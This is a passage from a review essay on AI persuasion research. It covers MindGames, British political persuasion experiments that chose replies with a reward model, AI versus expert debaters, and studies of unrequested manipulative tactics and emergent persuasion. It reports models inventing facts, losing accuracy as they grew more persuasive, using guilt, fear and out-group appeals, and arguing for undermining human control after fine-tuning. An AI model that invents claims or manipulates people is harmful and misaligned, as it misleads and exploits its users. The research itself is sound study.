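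The same was true of the human persuaders, whose disclosures would have won over the bot in 2% of the hidden games in the second experiment, although people playing against the actual bot had won 29%. The human persuaders also asked far fewer questions once they were talking to people. People evidently can plan in the way the bot requires but don't bother when the listener is easier to persuade. A low score on this check therefore doesn't show that a persuader can't plan.

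Part of the gap arises because the bot sticks to its earlier favourite in a tie, whereas a person may switch to please the persuader. In the second experiment, listeners made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose something different that was equally good by their assigned values, and in 19% they chose something better. They almost never did worse. Some rounds contained a proposal that suited both players better than the listener's starting choice, so the persuader could often win without leaving the listener worse off. It is therefore hard to say that o3 tricked people out of what they wanted.

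A listener who clicked at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, so the 7.5% chance rate is low for human listeners. But random clicking would also have produced many choices worse than the bot's, and the second experiment had almost none, which suggests its listeners weren't clicking at random. The evidence is weaker in the third experiment, because the team could only estimate what people valued. o3's 10 wins in 23 games in the hidden condition are compatible with listeners choosing at random, but its 17 wins in 18 games in the revealed condition are not.

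Moore and colleagues also draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. In this theory, people process a message by one of two routes. On the central route, they are motivated and able to examine the argument, and they change their minds if it holds up. On the peripheral route, which takes less effort and is more common, they respond to cues such as how confident or well informed the speaker seems. Persuaders can supply these cues without knowing anything about the particular listener. A strong general argument can also work by the central route, but Moore and colleagues expect that tailored arguments would work better on listeners who think carefully, and that people would outperform o3 at persuading such listeners.

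Nobody has tested that prediction with this game, and the experiments didn't measure which route listeners were using. Listeners in the second experiment had a financial incentive to choose well and almost never chose worse than the bot would have, so they can't have been responding to confidence alone. But o3 invented some of what it told listeners about food waste and kelp, and careful thought does little to protect listeners from false details they can't check.

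### How reliable the comparison is

Each listener chose a proposal before any messages, and the team excluded games in which this choice didn't match the listener's assigned or estimated values. That removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and three in five in the third. In the third, it removed about three quarters of o3's games but only half of the human persuaders'. The listeners made these choices before reading anything, so o3 can't have caused the difference. But the remaining groups are small, and they contain only listeners whose first choice fitted the scoring rule.

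Putting the excluded games back changes some of the results. In the third experiment, o3 no longer scores significantly higher in the revealed condition than in the hidden condition. The finding that o3 gained more than people from seeing the listener's values also disappears, though it would not have remained significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses even with those games excluded. However, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition becomes significant. Its lead in the revealed condition holds with or without the excluded games, and people do not outperform o3 at persuading human listeners in any version of the analysis.

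It is less clear why o3 succeeded. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by flooding conversations with facts, which people tolerated but the bot penalized. Yet o3 still had an advantage in the second experiment after they adjusted for message length and the number of different facts disclosed. The number of facts made no detectable difference, and longer messages were associated with less success. These adjustments are rough because o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's fewer than 90, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of who was writing. The fact count also covers only the nine facts in the game and excludes claims that o3 invented, so it doesn't measure information density.

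### Why o3 failed against the bot

People in conversation normally offer relevant information without waiting for exactly the right question, but the bot never did, and it answered anything it couldn't use with a stock message about being a perfectly rational agent. A model trained on cooperative human conversation might be especially bad at dealing with such a listener. Human persuaders faced the same bot, but people may be quicker to recognise a machine that needs direct questions.

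The bot also misread some messages. A human rater checked 74 of the persuaders' messages from across the experiments and found that 34 contained a disclosure, eight of which GPT-4o had missed. The check doesn't show whether GPT-4o misread o3's wordier messages more often than people's plain statements. Such errors may have lost o3 some games, but o3 won 65% with the same bot in the revealed condition, so they can't account for most of its failures.

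Human listeners often volunteered information that the bot did not. Moore and colleagues give the example of a listener asking which option would bring the greatest environmental benefits, which reveals what the listener wants. With a talkative listener, the hidden condition becomes much like the revealed one, where o3 excels. This probably explains some of o3's improvement, but not all of it. If o3 had used the volunteered information to choose exactly the right facts, its disclosures would also have persuaded the bot, but they seldom would have.

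o3's 65% in the revealed condition matters for the question of planning. Moore and colleagues argue that a persuader could do well there by association, simply matching the facts to the listener's preferences. That seems too modest. Praising one's own proposal isn't enough in this game, and the persuader has to notice that some true and apparently harmless facts would send the listener to a third proposal. A persuader that does this reliably must be making something like a prediction of how the listener will choose after each possible disclosure. In the four-level scheme, that is at least one-step prediction.

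The 2025 paper also suggests that working through the consequences before answering helps. In the revealed condition, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 won about 78% and 70% of their games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, won 20% or less.

In the hidden condition, o1-preview won about 20% of games under the ordinary instructions, which was not significantly above the team's 10% chance rate. Moore and colleagues then tried several variations, with 20 games each. When they first showed o1-preview one well-played game, it won 60%. When they replaced free conversation with a menu on which the model had to specify each turn which questions to ask and which facts to disclose, it won 80%. A written hint that it might ask questions didn't help. The models without lengthy reasoning asked more questions in all the variations but won no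 more often, so asking questions was not enough by itself.

The menu also removed GPT-4o's sorting of messages, and 20 games is a small sample. Even so, o1-preview could evidently find out what a listener wanted and use the answers when the menu offered questions as an option. Its main weakness in ordinary conversation was that it didn't ask questions on its own. The team didn't report the same test with o3, but o3's results against the bot show the same pattern.

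### No evidence of planning and evidence of no planning

The results with human listeners show that o3 didn't need to question people to persuade them. Because o3 could have succeeded without planning, its success isn't evidence of planning theory of mind. But the results leave open whether o3 was planning. It might reasonably have skipped the questions if it expected listeners to volunteer what they wanted. It could also have considered how a listener would react to a claim about food waste before making it, and the transcripts would look the same.

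The hidden games against the bot come closest to evidence of no planning, since a good planner would have asked about the bot's values early and then disclosed very little. o3's 6% is evidence that it planned poorly there. Moore and colleagues accept that the cause could be something other than a lack of causal understanding, such as trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what the bot already knew.

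A persuader that asks questions to learn what a listener thinks should ask fewer when it already has that information. Human persuaders facing the bot asked 6.1 questions per game when the information was hidden and 3.4 when it was revealed. With role-playing listeners, o3 asked more when the information was revealed, 2.2 questions compared with 0.4 when it was hidden. It was not asking the extra questions to get information it lacked about the listener.

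This is good evidence that o3 persuaded people without first finding out what they thought, and weaker evidence that it had no plan of any kind. o3 also dates from April 2025. More recently, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 completed about 80% of tasks in which it had to plan actions that would give simulated characters particular beliefs.

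## The British political persuasion experiments: facts in bulk and replies chosen by predicted effect

In MindGames, o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing about themselves, but the researchers could only infer from its messages how it chose its words. Hackenburg and colleagues controlled part of that choice in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (preprint July 2025, *Science* December 2025). They trained some models to copy conversations in which people had changed their minds, and had others draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to persuade the listener most. Training on those conversations made no detectable difference, but choosing among drafts made open models about a third more persuasive.

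The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, with 19 models and 707 political positions. To compare imitation with choosing replies by predicted effect, the team used two open models from Meta, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The team fine-tuned the base models on 100,000 ordinary conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, so both had only imitation training. ChatGPT wrote those conversations, however, so some influence of human ratings may have reached the models indirectly. When prompted to persuade, the models moved opinion by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. Imitation training was evidently enough to make models persuasive in live conversation, as it had been for single articles and messages in earlier experiments.

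### Copying successful conversations and choosing among drafts

To choose conversations for fine-tuning the Llama models, the team first discarded those with models that had persuaded less, on average, than a single written message from GPT-4o. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, which left 9,270 for training.

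Choosing among drafts took more machinery:

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations from the first study and cut each one off after every turn, so that a single conversation produced several partial ones.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which read a partial conversation and predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To discourage it from memorizing its training data, they also had it predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation.
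3. In the new experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies each time a participant sent a message.
4. The reward model scored all 12, and the software sent the participant the highest scorer.

The last two steps happened at every turn. The team also tried this with commercial models whose developers had already given them extensive further training. For these models, it used 12 drafts in the second study and 20 in the third.

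| Method | Models | Effect without it (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 7.3 | +0.26, not significant |
| Sending the best-scoring draft | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Sending the best-scoring draft | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 9.8 | +0.63 |

The small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Combining the two methods gave no significant extra benefit. For the commercial models, choosing among drafts made no difference in the second study (−0.08 points) and a small difference in the third (+0.80).

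### Why the best of twelve helps

A model's possible replies at a given moment vary in persuasiveness. If their effects follow a normal distribution, the probability that one draft falls below a point x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), and the probability that all 12 do is Φ(x)^12. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.944, so x is about 1.59. The best of 12 drafts therefore has a median effect about 1.59 standard deviations above the average, and a mean effect about 1.63 above it.

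The reward model can't see how persuasive a draft really is, so it captures only part of this. If its scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, and the true effects have a standard deviation of σ points, then

expected gain from one choice ≈ 1.63 × ρ × σ

For example, if the drafts varied by 2 points and the correlation were 0.3, one choice would gain about 1 point. Each additional draft helps less, and the multiplier is only 1.87 even with 20 drafts.

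The commercial models may have benefited less because σ or ρ was lower for them. Hackenburg and colleagues think training may have made these models' replies more consistent, which would lower σ and leave the reward model less to choose between. The reward model may also have been worse at ranking their drafts, which would lower ρ and have the same effect. A crude estimate, which treats a whole conversation as a single choice, puts the product of ρ and σ at about 1.4 points for the Llama models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third study.

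### Why copying added so little

How far a conversation moves someone's opinion depends on the person's knowledge, mood and stubbornness as well as on what the model writes. If measured opinion change is normally distributed, the quarter of conversations with the largest change average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. But if a conversation's quality had a correlation of only 0.2 with the measured change, those conversations would average 0.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A model that copied them would mostly be copying ordinary conversations with unusually persuadable people.

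The reward model was trained on the same noisy measurements, but it included the failures as well as the successes, so it could learn patterns across all of them. The software then applied the model to new drafts at every turn, whereas fine-tuning used the measurements only once, to decide which conversations went into the training set.

The fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the Llama models detectably more persuasive. Accuracy may have risen because most of the conversations in the pool came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models.

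This null result seems inconsistent with *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which fine-tuning on arguments clearly helped. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models could do before fine-tuning. Dalmiere's model may have gained partly by learning to do the task at all, whereas the Llama models could already hold a conversation and argue for a position. Imitation may teach a model to argue but add little once it can. Dalmiere's participants also read finished texts, where a single well-built argument may matter more than in a conversation.

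The two studies' results on feedback about persuasion conflict less than they seem to. A gain of 2.3 points is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation if the standard deviation of opinions is about 25 points, and Dalmiere's experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size from preference optimization.

### Whether choosing among twelve replies counts as planning

There is a good case that choosing replies by predicted effect counts as planning. Drafting and scoring replies is search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, and the objective here concerns the listener's future. The scores were trained to predict opinion change at the end of the conversation rather than the immediate reaction, so a reply can score highest even if its effect comes only later. For example, asking the woman with the blood-pressure tablets why she stopped taking them could score highest if similar questions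 had come before large changes of opinion in the training data.

On the other hand, the system doesn't predict the woman's possible answers or plan replies to them. Once she replies, it starts again with 12 new drafts. It resembles a chess program that tries each legal move once and picks the position with the best estimated chances. Such a program can play decent chess without working through lines of play if its estimates are good, because they summarize the results of many earlier games. The reward model could also score drafts by learned associations between kinds of text and changes of opinion, without a causal picture of anyone's beliefs.

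Choosing replies by predicted effect seems best described as one-step search. It belongs with one-step prediction in the four-level scheme, although the score predicts an effect later than the listener's next reaction. The result counts against a pure imitation account of persuasion, because predicting listeners' responses at runtime produced a gain that copying successful conversations did not. It does not support the idea that persuasion requires multi-step planning.

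The Llama models moved opinion by about 9.6 points with selection, and by three quarters as much without it. The commercial models already moved opinion by 9.8 points before any external selection, though nobody knows what they computed internally.

If Byrnes is right that search over outcomes makes a system ruthless, choosing replies purely for their predicted effect should weaken standards that the score doesn't measure, such as accuracy. Choosing among drafts reduced the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, but simply prompting a model to argue with facts reduced accuracy much more.

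### Facts, scale and accuracy

The team assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The plainest prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others added a strategy such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present new facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. A prompt for "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the listener's views before offering any arguments, did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

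Asking questions first made models less persuasive in political conversation, even though a persuader in MindGames had to ask questions to beat the bot. The questions may have used up turns that the model could have spent arguing, and human canvassers may be better at asking them.

Prompts that led models to make more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but the 95% interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were so few prompts. The team estimates that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

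Information density doesn't obviously explain why choosing among drafts worked. Choosing among drafts added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. That rate may not carry over from prompts to reply selection, but the reward model's scores probably reflected something besides the number of facts, such as how well an argument answered what the participant had just written.

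Scale had a modest effect on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.59 points across all the models, and 1.83 among those with the same chat training. Among commercial models, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points even though the team believed they were the same size, a larger difference than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's further training presumably made the difference, but the company keeps its methods private, so the gain can't be credited to approval-based training in particular. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the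 most persuasive and Grok the least.

Most of what the models told people in the British experiments was true. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals, rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell in several of the conditions that increased persuasion:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted to use facts, and 78% of the time with other prompts.
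- Accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower in that version than in the less persuasive August 2024 version.
- In the 500 conversations that the team's statistical model expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the team told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't more persuasive after the team adjusted for the total number of claims.

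*Just the Facts* (2026) later tested the role of facts directly by having people who believed conspiracy theories talk to an AI about them. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief by about 7 points less than the standard version did. An AI that could give facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the standard version. Evidently, an AI can change minds by explaining why a claim is wrong, even when it isn't instructed to change them.

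In the same experiment, asking the AI to be concise roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening the effect, which casts some doubt on the idea that bulk is what matters. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss, since the uncertainty in a similar comparison was about 4 points in either direction. Or a few relevant facts may be enough to undermine a specific false belief, while many more can bear on a broad policy question.

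### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If AI persuades largely by supplying information quickly, skilled people should match it only when it has to slow down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the political experiments, the team prompted them to argue with facts. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

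| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
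| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over the coached debaters is calculated from the second experiment alone. Its lead before coaching, calculated the same way from the first experiment, was 6.0 points.

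The team then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The constrained version wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller than the normal version's, and its estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

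If the AI had won because it could better predict what would change a particular person's mind, it should have kept some advantage at equal length, but it only tied with the debaters. The tie doesn't show that the AI couldn't make such predictions, though. The debaters presumably thought about their listeners, and the constrained AI did as well as they did.

Slowing the AI also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between humans and AI. However, they didn't vary the number of claims separately from message length and speed. Shorter messages also leave less room for explanation, and slower ones give listeners more time to think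 of objections.

As in the 2025 experiments, accuracy mattered less than quantity. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The team had told Claude to explain what donations achieve because earlier research supported that strategy, so this result also reflects a choice made by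 people.

Much of the effect on opinion was temporary. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. All of these persuaders were strangers communicating by text, so the comparison doesn't cover people the participants already trusted, such as friends or doctors.

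### Personal information and the listener's own resistance

Personalization, where a model of the listener would seem to matter most, added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 in the 2025 experiments. To personalize replies, the team put participants' initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, included personal details in the fine-tuning data, or gave those details to the reward model. None of these three methods added more than 1 point in any study.

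The small benefit of personalization in the British experiments doesn't necessarily conflict with the large advantage that Salvi and colleagues found for GPT-4 with personal information. They compared it with people who lacked that information, so their result combines the benefit of personalization with the benefit of using GPT-4 instead of a person. If personalization helped as little as it did in the British experiments, most of GPT-4's advantage came from something other than personalization. However, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people in all, in which personalized ChatGPT messages were more influential than generic ones.

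The small effect of personal details in the British experiments also doesn't show that the models didn't adapt to participants. Even without those details, a model could read everything the participant wrote, which may have been more useful than knowing their age or party. On real policy questions, unlike in MindGames, an argument that persuades one person may also persuade most others.

Some of AI's influence may come from how people behave when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less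 and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI.

This route to influence requires no skill at reading the listener, but it may not operate on every subject. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs changed regardless of whether they saw their partner as a machine or a person.

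Differences in how much participants argued back could also explain part of the result with the slowed-down AI. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version. If some of them took it for a person and so argued back more, giving fewer facts was not the only reason it lost 4.2 points.

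## Manipulative tactics that no one requested, and whether they count as manipulation

In most experiments so far, someone told the model to persuade. But a model may have learned guilt trips and scare stories from human text, and it might use them when its instructions don't mention them. It might even argue for a view when nobody asked it to. Researchers have recently looked for both behaviours and found some of each, though they measure persuasion and manipulation much more loosely than they measure opinion change.

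### A goal without instructions on how to reach it

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies that Google DeepMind ran using its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two fictitious supplements. After giving their final view, participants could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

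A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments and never talked to the model. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. For the rest, the model's instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The researchers tracked eight of these "cues":

- appeals to guilt
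- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions the listener relies on
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Conversations lasted at least five turns. If cues occurred independently at the lower rate, a conversation with five replies would have about a 37% chance (1 − 0.912^5) of containing at least one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower.

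The model in the 8.8% condition was told to persuade but chose its own tactics. To test the model without a persuasive goal, the team had another language model play the participant. In these simulations, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the instructions called for them, 22.3% when the model had only the goal of persuading, and 1.9% when its task was to help the participant decide. Simulated participants evidently drew out more cues than real ones, but the drop from 22.3% to 1.9% suggests that the goal accounts for most of the unrequested tactics.

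All these rates depend on a language model that judged whether each reply contained a cue. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of harder cases, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts' labels on a small sample matched the judge's only slightly more often than by chance, and didn't match laypeople's at all. So the 8.8% is a rough estimate. The difference between the conditions is more trustworthy, because the same judge scored both.

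The next table shows how often people changed sides, among those who began by leaning away from the option that the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with a goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, so cues and influence can be compared directly only on that subject. In those conversations, cues became more than three times as common, while the share of people changing sides rose by three percentage points, which could be chance. Instructions to manipulate did make the model more effective at changing minds about supplements, and at strengthening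 the views of people who already leaned towards the promoted fund.

The health results are hard to interpret. Participants rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the listener's surroundings. These are uncorrected correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or US to commit money in the policy and health studies, although their existing beliefs strengthened less.

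Gemini could evidently change minds without relying much on these eight tactics. This is consistent with the British experiments, in which information density predicted persuasion well. A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor guide to a model's influence.

### Persuasion in everyday advice

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied chatbots that had not been given a goal of persuading anyone. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question a user might ask a chatbot. A language model then simulated users with 15 styles of reply, from venting to correcting the chatbot's mistakes, in conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model labelled each of the chatbots' replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

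It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies. The most common was "logical appeal", in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting a matter in a way that emphasizes one side), in 34.3%. Of the top human comments on the original posts, 63.4% contained a technique. The human commenters used logical appeals much less often, in 22.6% of comments, and relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. Threats were the only technique that appeared in the human comments but never in the models' replies.

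The audit found persuasion in 99.96% of replies, so its measure can't separate persuading from answering. In the forum where people ask for simple explanations, 82% of replies contained a logical appeal, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain something without giving reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive. They used simulated users, so the audit can't show whether anyone's opinion would have changed.

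The audit's comparisons are more informative than its total. The models encouraged the user in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, which suggests that their techniques depended on the subject, much as people's do in conversation. The user's style of reply made little difference. When the researchers asked for persuasion, the models' use of framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. So the models used persuasive techniques in almost every ordinary conversation, but the mix of techniques was quite different when they were told to persuade.

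If a model had chosen its techniques by working out what would persuade each user, it would probably have varied them more between a user who was venting and one who was correcting its mistakes. The uniformity fits better with the model associating the techniques with the topic. But this is weak evidence, because labels as broad as "logical appeal" would hide most changes in the arguments themselves.

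### How harmless arguments can teach a model to argue unprompted

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a model try to persuade users without being told to. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 600 claims that ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. For each claim, a simulated user said they didn't believe it. The instructions named the claim and asked the model to respond "accordingly", without mentioning persuasion. A language model then judged whether the reply tried to convince the user of the claim.

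Chang and colleagues compared two ways of changing the model. One, activation steering, does not change its weights. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a trait, then push the activity in that direction while the model writes. The team steered the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and also along a direction extracted from examples of persuasion. The steered models showed the first three traits as expected, but none of the four directions reliably made the model argue more.

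This isn't surprising for the sycophantic direction, because the simulated users had just said they rejected the claim, and a more sycophantic model would agree with them rather than argue. The persuasion direction's failure is more puzzling, and may mean only that the team found a poor direction or applied it too weakly.

Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The team fine-tuned the model on the Anthropic collection of arguments that Dalmiere and colleagues used, after removing the 280 written to be deceptive. The collection covers subjects chosen to be neither polarized nor malicious. The team fine-tuned a separate copy on harmful replies in the voice of an evil character. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim.

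| Type of claim | Original model | After harmless arguments | After evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% | 29% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% | 30% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on truthful arguments about harmless subjects more than doubled how often the model argued for conspiracy theories. When one user condemned kidnapping and torture, the model suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm. The fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the arguments it was shown, so it never rewarded the model for changing anyone's mind.

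Each prompt in the training data was a claim and each reply was an argument about it, so the model may simply have learned to answer any claim with an argument, without any wish to persuade. This could include claims that its earlier training had taught it to treat more carefully. This explanation would also account for why steering and fine-tuning had such different effects, since steering a model towards a personality doesn't teach it to answer claims with arguments.

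The evidence comes from one small model and one training run per dataset. The team didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and the rise from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims would be about four claims if the six types were equally common. The scoring also didn't count arguing against a claim as persuasion, so a model that vigorously debunked a conspiracy theory was scored as not persuading. Even so, the rise from 23% to 59% is large enough to take seriously.

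### Four ways to characterize manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, but their judge assessed only the words. A reply can contain an appeal to guilt whether or not the appeal is deliberate. Calling such a reply manipulation therefore requires deciding whether manipulation needs an intention and, if so, whose.

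Philosophers haven't settled what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, charm and making someone doubt their own judgement. It groups most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that a single definition could cover all the tactics.

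Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't propose their own definition for AI.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Manipulation doesn't strictly require this incentive, since an untrained system producing random text could, with extremely low probability, write something highly manipulative. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice to come from incentives in training. In the case of imitation, they attribute the problem to the training data rather than the training objective.

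"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines intent in terms of reasoning or planning, but it also discusses a stricter test by Ashton, inspired by criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A chatbot that flatters a user clearly has alternatives and may see the user's pleased reply. Whether it foresees that reply depends on its internal computation, and it is unclear what would count as a benefit to a system that has finished training.

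Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. People who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But it isn't clear what people must be unaware of. Someone may know that they are talking to an AI but not how its developers trained it or what goal an operator put in its instructions.

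Harm is perhaps the hardest axis to measure, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which changes are bad. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and people disagree about whether this is harmful, beneficial or both. If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, a system that chooses maths exercises for students would manipulate them whenever it taught them something, because it is supposed to change what they believe.

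Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account of manipulation partly to exclude accidents. A system that tries random actions during training might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, but it seems wrong to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently. They contrast such accidents with influence that is part of a "deliberate, systematic pattern". But training can produce a pattern that is systematic without being deliberate. A model that reliably flatters because flattery earned high ratings isn't doing so by accident, but it may not be planning anything either. Distinguishing only between accidents and plans therefore leaves out systems whose influence comes from imitation or approval-seeking.

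### How much intention manipulation requires

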